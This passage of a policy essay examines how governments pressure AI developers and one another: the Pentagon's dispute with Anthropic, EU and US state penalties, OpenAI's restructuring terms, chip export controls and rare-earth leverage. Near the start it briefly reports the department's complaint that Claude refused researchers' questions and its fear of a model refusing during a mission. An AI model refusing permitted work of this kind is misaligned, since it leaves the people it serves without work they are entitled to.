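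The department's two examples were that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, and that the majority found this fear reasonable. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law required malicious intent, as the other law did.

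The two courts also drew opposite conclusions about Anthropic's speech from the same events. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company had spoken out and had been harmed, but held that the cause was its refusal of a contract term. The timing gives some support to that reading, since Hegseth set a deadline for accepting the term and acted when it passed. But a department that only wanted a more dependable supplier could have ended the contract and bought from OpenAI. Hegseth also tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic at all, which looks more like punishment.

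In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes the ruling, pointing out that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, and that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals. The firm also questions how far the court's reasoning extends, since a logistics company that would not send employees into a war zone without protection might also be a supply chain risk.

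On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

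Neither side has moved much in the meantime. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much wider than the two limits Anthropic describes, both of which it has kept.

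### What the penalty cost

Anthropic grew very quickly after the designation. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives its revenue for the second and third quarters of 2026 and for the first nine months, and subtracting the two quarters from the nine-month total gives the first quarter. The growth rates come from Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*.

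| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First (designation in March) | 4.7 | 132% |
| Second | 11.6 | 144% |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% |

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so losing them was a smaller danger than losing other customers. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." He said hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from work connected with the department alone were at risk.

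The growth figures do not show that Rao was wrong, because no one knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute. Even if the dispute had cost it $3 billion in sales by the end of September, the loss would be hard to detect in those figures. Without the dispute, its revenue for the nine months would then have been about $36 billion instead of $33 billion, and its growth over the previous year about 1,300 percent instead of 1,200 percent.

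Anthropic also faced the full penalty only briefly. Lin blocked the widest measures within a month, and the designation that survived applies only to work on the department's contracts. A contractor may still use Claude in unrelated parts of its business, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses. As of 19 October, according to Steptoe, the department hadn't posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. We therefore can't tell much from the revenue figures about what a full ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic would have done.

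The dispute does not explain the slower third quarter either. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to customers' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps users' data, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and perhaps the season. Anthropic still warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts, however the litigation ends, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

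The department also gave Anthropic little reason to think that yielding later would help. In June, Fortune reports, Hegseth boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever." If Anthropic believed him, it would have put the chance of relief, r, close to zero. By then the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, so it may no longer have wanted a concession.

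### An order that Anthropic obeyed

That same month, Anthropic immediately complied with a government order on a different matter. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not comply and keep selling the models, so it switched them off for everyone and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. Commerce lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Anthropic restored the models.

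Within four months, Anthropic had defied one department and obeyed another, probably because both the law and the demand were different. Hegseth needed Anthropic to sign a contract, which it was entitled to refuse. The Commerce Department was using export controls, which bind a company whether it agrees or not and carry criminal penalties for deliberate violations. Anthropic lost several weeks of sales by obeying the Commerce Department, but it did not have to abandon a principle it had defended in public.

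The episode is encouraging for anyone who wants a government to be able to halt the release of a dangerous model. An agency with clear legal authority took two frontier models away from all their users without a court case or a long negotiation. But the models had already finished training, and the order did not stop Anthropic from working on their successors.

### From removing limits to imposing them

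A government could also make safety testing a condition of its contracts, but this would give it little leverage over a large developer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $184 million a day, so the Pentagon contract was worth at most roughly 26 hours of revenue. Barring contractors from using the company's products would be a much heavier penalty, but Lin's ruling suggests that a government needs a law that clearly covers the case and must avoid seeming to punish criticism.

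The D.C. Circuit's reasoning, if it survives, could help with the first of those problems. It would allow the department to exclude a supplier that rejects a contract term the department considers essential to national security, and a future administration could make testing such a term. But the same reasoning let the present administration exclude a supplier because of its safety restrictions. A developer can't prepare for both uses, so a penalty whose purpose changes with each election is unlikely to produce lasting restraint.

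Anthropic's refusal also shows that V, the target's loss from meeting the demand, can be large even when the financial loss is small. Deleting two clauses would have cost the company almost nothing, but it risked billions to protect its principles, its reputation and its standing with its own staff. A chief executive who believes equally strongly that a pause is wrong might hold out in the same way, though he would probably get less public support. Refusing the Pentagon made Claude the most downloaded app in the United States, but customers seem very unlikely to reward a company for refusing a safety test.

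The Pentagon also needed only one good model, so it could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused. A government that wants to prevent dangerous training cannot get around a company's refusal by turning to another, so it will have to compel the company that refused.

### European fines and market access

The European Union has the most developed law for compelling AI companies. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

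A maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' sales, whether a company turns over €1 billion or €100 billion. The maximum is a larger share of turnover only for companies below €500 million, because it is never less than €15 million.

However, a maximum fine based on the previous year's turnover is small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, so the maximum fine in 2026 would have been about $138 million. By the third quarter, the company was taking in that much revenue every 18 hours. A developer that gained even a week's lead by skipping a risk assessment could gain more than it lost to the fine.

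Losing the European market could cost a developer far more than the maximum fine. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Suppose a developer makes a fifth of its sales in Europe. Closing that market for 55 days would cost it 11 days' total sales, the same as the maximum fine, and closing it for a year would cost 73 days' sales. A company can also pay a fine once and carry on, whereas the lost sales continue until it complies, which is what Schelling thought compellence usually needs.

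The two powers differ less in law than in economic effect. Under the Act, the Commission can request that a developer withdraw a model, and a developer that ignores the request faces a fine under the same 3 percent cap. Most of the pressure would come from European businesses, which would be reluctant to keep building products on a model the Commission wanted off the market.

There is hardly any enforcement to judge yet. The Commission could not use these powers before 2 August 2026, and it must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. It seems not to have fined anyone under Article 101 yet. Most of the leading developers had already signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025 and has not visibly suffered for that.

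Older cases suggest that closing a market can work quickly when the government's demands are modest. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then published a list of conditions. OpenAI restored the service four weeks after blocking it, having added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the €15 million fine in court.

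In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Within days X, the social network that hosts Grok, restricted the feature. Authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations by then, so the bans weren't the only pressure. In both the Italian and the Grok cases, the company could satisfy the regulator by changing its product and still keep selling it, an option it would not have if a government demanded that it stop training.

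### What American states can require

With no federal law on frontier AI safety, several American states have written their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both apply mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois legislators went further in SB 315, which provides for independent audits. Audits would address a weakness of the other two laws, which leave the state relying largely on companies' own reports.

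New York can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue. The table measures these fines and the other penalties against that revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
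| Maximum EU fine on 2025 turnover | $138 million | 18 hours |
| Loss of the whole Pentagon contract | $200 million | 26 hours |
| Maximum EU fine on 2026 turnover, if the fourth quarter matches the third | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| Loss for a year of a market that provides a fifth of sales | $13.5 billion | 73 days |

Small fines can still be enough when a law demands little. Publishing a safety plan takes a developer little more than staff time, and Anthropic supported SB 53 before it became law. Unlike the White House Accord, these laws also let a state enforce a company's promises. If a developer breaks its published plan, the attorney general can sue, and the bad publicity could easily cost the developer more than the fine.

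The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, whose signature the bill needed, negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the text close to California's. Much of the industry's resistance faded as the bill changed from limiting releases to requiring disclosure, and the leading developers could accept the final law without changing their plans very much.

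### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained stronger terms from OpenAI in 2025 without fining it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company that could raise money more easily. State officials are responsible for protecting charitable assets, and OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. The two attorneys general could therefore go to court and hold up the plan, so OpenAI needed their consent.

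OpenAI was also short of time. SoftBank had made part of a very large investment depend on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI gave up its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. The attorneys general announced in October that they would not object to the revised version, and they attached conditions:

- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
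- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes and stop a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk standards.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings as an observer.

The AI laws of California and New York do not provide the power to stop a release. OpenAI's negotiation with the two offices met nearly every condition for successful coercion. OpenAI had no substitute for the officials' consent, and it could keep its business model. It also got its reward at once, when the offices dropped their objections, so it didn't have to trust them for long.

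But the results depend on the committee, whose members are OpenAI's own directors. The attorneys general did not secure outside testing or set a standard for when the committee must act. OpenAI held back several models in 2026, but it isn't clear that the committee has ever overruled the company's managers. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms, but they have already given the consent that OpenAI negotiated to get. They would have comparable leverage again only if OpenAI needed something else from them.

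Anthropic, Meta and Google were never charities, so no attorney general could have blocked them from restructuring on these grounds. But they need other official approvals, such as merger clearances, export licences and building permits. A government could attach safety conditions to any of these if the law allowed it to consider safety. A planning board that may consider only noise, water and traffic, for example, can't lawfully demand a model evaluation.

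### Refusing permits for data centres

Building permits are the approval AI companies need most often. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centres, estimated that residents and officials blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025. New York State has since introduced a one-year pause on data-centre permits.

Anthropic told investors that this increasingly organised opposition could make it harder to obtain computing power, and that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. By the company's own account, permits have some of the qualities of a chokepoint.

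So far, though, refusals seem to have secured no limits on how anyone trains or tests a model, and few opponents asked for any. They mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and they have made progress on these subjects. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. Anthropic made a similar promise about electricity prices the next month. The companies conceded roughly what their opponents wanted, which suggests that a clear demand about safety might achieve more than the record so far implies, although meeting it would cost the companies more than contributing to electricity bills.

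New York's pause is denial of means rather than coercion, because it expires after a fixed time whatever a developer does. It also applies only within that state.

Denial is a weak form of pressure when a company can build elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a huge data centre called Project Blue, which would have given it city water. The developer redesigned the cooling system to use far less water and went ahead on the same land, outside the city's limits. That autumn, Microsoft withdrew a proposal in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. These changes took time and money, but they did not reduce the computing power that the companies planned to build.

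An American state would have more influence if neighbouring states made the same demand, for the same reason that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions grew stronger with each new member. Instead, states usually compete for data centres with tax breaks. A federal permit requirement would stop companies from avoiding the demand by building in another state, though they could still build in Canada or the Persian Gulf.

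### How companies push back

Companies weigh a penalty before deciding whether to comply, but they also try to make the government less able or less willing to impose it. Anthropic did this by suing in San Francisco, where Lin suspended the most damaging measures seventeen days later. A safety law would face similar challenges. xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over a law that requires developers to describe their training data, arguing among other things that it compels speech and takes trade secrets. A developer could make much the same argument against having to publish its test results. Its case would be weaker if Congress or a state legislature had clearly authorised the demand, but even a failed lawsuit may delay enforcement for a year or two, which is long enough for several generations of frontier models.

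Political spending can stop a penalty from becoming law. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others, supports candidates who oppose strict state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules. These sums are small for companies that earn more than $100 million a day, so they can afford to spend heavily even if each dollar has little effect.

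This spending has had mixed results. California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, then signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In December 2025, President Trump sided with much of the industry by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But investors expected the Congress elected in November 2026 to be tougher on AI companies, so the spending does not seem to have produced a legislature friendly to the industry.

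Companies can also withhold their products. Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the EU in 2024, complaining that European rules were unpredictable. Altman suggested in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. Leaving would have given his competitors a rich market, which may explain why he backed down.

Canada offers a clearer test, because two companies responded differently to the same law. In 2023 it required large platforms to pay news publishers. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada and has not restored it. Google threatened to do the same but agreed to pay about C$100 million a year after the government capped what it would owe. News was a small part of what people did on Facebook, so Meta lost little by dropping it, while a search engine without news is a noticeably worse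 product. By this logic, an AI developer would be more willing to withhold a single model from a country than to leave the country altogether. The threat of withdrawal will become more serious as hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on the developer's models, because a government that provoked a withdrawal would disrupt its own services.

The threat to move is most useful to a company before it has built anything, because it can't easily move a finished data centre. It can move its headquarters fairly easily, at least on paper. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and its agreement with the state's attorney general the following month included a commitment to stay.

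The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in his work on mining and oil companies. A foreign company had more bargaining power while a government was courting its investment. Once it had built a mine, it could not leave without losing that investment, and governments then raised taxes or rewrote the terms. AI companies may end up in the same position. Refusing a permit is easiest before construction starts, but a government that wants continuing access for inspectors may find the owner of a finished data centre easier to persuade. The comparison is imperfect because chips, unlike a mine, lose their value within a few years. A developer that dislikes the new terms could let its old site run down and put the next generation of chips somewhere else.

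## Whether other countries can compel the United States or China

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. If neither government restrains its own developers, other countries would have to pressure the two most powerful states in the world to do so. How much pressure they could apply depends first on what they control.

### Who holds the chokepoints

Several countries share the work of making an advanced AI chip. Nvidia and other American companies design it, using software mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. TSMC makes it in Taiwan with ASML's lithography machines and with chemicals and coating equipment from Japan, then packages it with memory mostly from South Korea. Many of the finished chips go to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have about three fifths of the world cloud computing market.

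| Stage | Where | Reliance on the United States | Reliance on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States | – | Minerals |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | NATO; light sources from San Diego | More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 |
| Manufacturing | Taiwan | Weapons; largest export market | About a quarter of exports |
| Memory | South Korea, plus one American company | 28,500 troops; equipment licences | Largest export market; memory factories |
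| Chemicals and coating equipment | Japan | Defence treaty; about 55,000 troops | Largest trading partner; rare earths |
| Cloud computing | United States | – | Little |

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all count on American help if they are attacked. They also need American goods and permissions. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, run memory factories in China and need licences from Washington to install American equipment there. MIRI similarly says that most countries that own many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

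The United States also claims legal authority over foreign goods made with American technology. In 2020 it used this claim to bar TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC complied even though Huawei was one of its biggest customers. Taiwan's dominant position in chipmaking has so far served US purposes.

China controls none of the advanced stages, but it dominates the supply of minerals that comes before them. These minerals include rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, weapons and electronics. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* puts China's share of rare-earth mining at about 60 percent, of processing at 90 percent and of permanent magnets at 94 percent.

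### American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this and later rules as intended to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier models need. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

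Washington has never offered to lift its export controls if China accepts safety rules for AI. The controls are meant to deny China the means to build powerful models, so we can't infer from China's conduct under them whether sanctions would get it to agree to limit training. They are still the nearest thing to a real test, because they show how far one government can hold back another's AI industry and how steadily it keeps up the effort.

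| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips |
| October 2023 | Barred the H800, which Nvidia had modified to satisfy the first rule |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the H200, in return for 25 percent |
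| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad |

Within eight months, Washington went from blocking the H20 chip to permitting the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese magnets. Washington was now willing to trade the controls, which should have raised Beijing's estimate of r, the chance of relief. But Washington wanted magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue in return, and did not ask for a safety test.

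China then made little use of the relief. Its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips. He thought China's chips were "probably many years behind," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Drezner's warning that targets learn to live without what a sender withholds seems to apply here. If Beijing prefers a worse chip whose supply nobody can cut off, an offer to resume sales is worth less to it than the difference in quality suggests.

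Chinese companies also got chips through smugglers. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in foreign data centres, because the controls covered hardware sales but not remote use. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that in July Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data centre operators to get more than half of their business from customers outside China.

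The November 2026 rule addresses renting. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times as many. The rule counts data centres that share work as one, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading a training run across linked sites.

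The rule can also apply to chips already in place. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers needs permission to later rent them to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters also need licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government suspects that companies there pass chips on to China. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers responded by suspending some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

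It is too early to say how much the rule will achieve. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider applications case by case, so they could still approve many. The rule's effect also depends heavily on whether foreign data centres check who really owns their customers.

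Divisions within the US government make its next step hard to predict. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its export control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Lutnick as favouring chip sales to China and Bessent as more hawkish. The rule appeared shortly after the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known opponent of the controls. A week later, Trump helped him return to the job.

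American models are still ahead. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. On an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September, while Xiaomi reported 46 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro and slightly less for two other leading Chinese models. A difference in index scores can't be converted precisely into months, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the chip controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money, which is good evidence that the bans hurt.

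The controls have probably denied China enough technology to slow it, but not enough to keep it far from the frontier. A lead of several months could matter a great deal in a race, but it is much shorter than the decades-long halt in MIRI's treaty. The United States achieved only this much despite having more influence over the supply chain than any other country.

### China's use of rare earths

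China showed in 2025 that pressure could also work on the United States. In December 2024 it had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers in response to tighter chip controls. When Trump announced steep tariffs the following April, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Manufacturers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for several days in May.

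By then American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. At talks in Geneva in May, the two governments cut them to 30 and 10 percent. Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back magnets and stopped sales of chip design software to China. It lifted that ban in July, after China agreed to speed up export licences for the magnets.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the autumn. At the end of September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce.

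| | Gave up or suspended | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The new ownership rule, half of a 20 percent tariff linked to fentanyl, port fees on Chinese ships | Its main chip controls, most tariffs |
| China | The October controls, the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, its halt on buying American soybeans | The April licences, a ban on sales to the American military |

Most of these concessions reversed measures that the two sides had introduced that year, so neither gained much overall. But Washington suspended an export control it had presented as a matter of national security. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the Chinese controls as powerful leverage that helped make Washington back down.

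China met the conditions that separated success from failure in the earlier cases. American factories could not replace the magnets quickly, so S became large within weeks. The demands were modest, since Trump could lower a tariff or suspend a rule without weakening the country's defences. Each side could also see almost at once whether the other had kept its word. A demand that the United States stop training frontier models would raise V enormously without changing S.

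Even on smaller matters, China's leverage has limits. The threat of reinstating its ban on critical mineral exports did not deter Washington from issuing the rule on rented chips. In November 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January instead of letting the ban resume. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who observes that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce, on 10 January. Beijing may be keeping the threat for negotiations over the truce.

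China's leverage may also shrink. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But the company's large new magnet factory will not open until about 2028, and until then the United States will find it hard to ignore a Chinese cutoff.

### What middle powers could withhold

No other country has leverage comparable to China's control over magnets, but several countries together could deny companies access to their customers. LaForge and Orr's proposed common entry requirement for AI companies relies on this collective leverage. It would put pressure on developers directly, and on Washington only through them.

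A rough calculation suggests that Washington might not give way, because it could respond with tariffs larger than the sales its companies would lose. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's sales had reached a rate of about $68 billion a year and OpenAI's about $50 billion. If the coalition's members accounted for a third of those sales, excluding the two companies would cost them about $39 billion a year. The European Union sells roughly $600 billion of goods to the United States each year, so an extra 10 percent tariff on them would come to about $60 billion. American buyers would pay part of that, but Washington could also put tariffs on the coalition's other members.

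The United States has already retaliated in this way. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies. Canada, which sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, dropped the tax two days later. In August Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against any country whose digital taxes or rules harmed American technology companies. A government that made safety testing a condition of sale could easily face the same threats, and losing access to American chips would also hurt its own AI industry.

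The European Union is a much larger market, and it also gave way in 2025. It had prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but did not use them, and accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports. Its trade commissioner said that security and the war in Ukraine had been at stake as well as trade. Europe was firmer in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland. The EU discussed using its retaliatory tariffs, American share prices fell, and Trump withdrew the threat after four days. European governments were defending territory and asking only that Trump drop a plan. They would probably be less united over how an American company tests its models.

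Making market access conditional on testing could still work without changing the US government's position. A developer can submit its models to foreign testers without its own government's permission, and if the test costs little, it may prefer that to losing a third of its sales. The US government would then have to choose between tolerating the arrangement and punishing its allies for it. Other countries could plausibly get tests and audits this way, but much less plausibly stop a training run, which both the company and its government would resist.

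Advanced lithography machines seem to give the Netherlands stronger leverage, because only ASML makes them, but that leverage would work slowly. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's most advanced exports until Washington accepted limits on AI, TSMC, Samsung and Intel would keep using the machines they already own, so the supply of chips would stop growing before it began to shrink. ASML could speed this up by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts, but that would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments do not set American AI policy.

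The United States could also retaliate quickly. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and an American export ban on them would stop ASML from building those machines for anyone. ASML sold about €33 billion of equipment and services in 2025, and the Netherlands relies on NATO for its defence. The Dutch government would be risking both ASML's sales and NATO's protection to press a demand that the United States could probably hold out against.

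So far, the United States and China have been the ones pressuring other countries. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019 at Washington's urging, and in 2023 it restricted some older ones too. China has pressed the Dutch as well. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left European carmakers short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order seven weeks after issuing it, when China had already begun to allow exports again.

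Lithography gives the Dutch even less leverage over China. China has never had the most advanced machines, so the Dutch can't threaten to cut off the supply. They could offer to sell the machines in return for limits on training, but Washington would almost certainly forbid the sale.

### Pax Silica

Washington is also tying the countries that hold the chokepoints more closely to its own policy. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

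In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, the signers agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together. The technologies include the goods, software and knowledge that AI supply chains need and that would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications. The signers also promise to help enforce one another's rules on these technologies, coordinate against economic coercion, and set up working groups. The declaration contains no penalties and sets no safety limits on AI models.

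Three of the countries that LaForge and Orr hope to recruit, India, Japan and South Korea, have therefore promised to help protect the supply chain on which American developers rely. The declaration does not stop them from also requiring safety tests, but a signer that withheld memory chips or chemicals to force a limit on American AI would be doing roughly what the declaration asks signers to oppose. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, although Washington has other ways to influence both.

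Membership has not protected the signers from American pressure. The rule on rented chips came out within a day of the declaration. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) shows that the rule imposes new licence requirements on shipments to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and immediately disrupts the business of some Israeli chip designers. These governments seem to have concluded that access to American technology is worth the inconvenience, so they are unlikely to threaten Washington over AI safety.

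According to Tseng, China's foreign ministry objected to the declaration, saying countries should not form "exclusive groupings" around AI. If Beijing sees the coalition as a way to keep China weak, it will be more suspicious of any safety rules the same countries propose.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Talks in Geneva in November 2026 showed what a large majority can obtain without applying pressure. The 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met to discuss autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment.

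The convention's members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. On 21 November, they agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. The text leaves open whether any rules will be legally enforceable (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year (Mother Jones, 2026).

The majority had nothing to threaten the objectors with. No state threatened to stop buying American, Russian or Israeli weapons until those countries accepted a limit, and many of the states that wanted a treaty depend on one of the three for arms. In the inequality, S was zero, so even a small V was enough for the objectors to refuse.

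The majority could write its own treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial restrictions. More than 120 states signed the resulting treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The United States still largely stopped using such mines, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. A treaty without the leading military powers may therefore affect their conduct a little through stigma, but it can't bind them. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty limiting frontier AI, because nearly all of the developers are in the United States and China.

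### Deterrence by sabotage

Threats of physical harm are an alternative to economic pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the great powers can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

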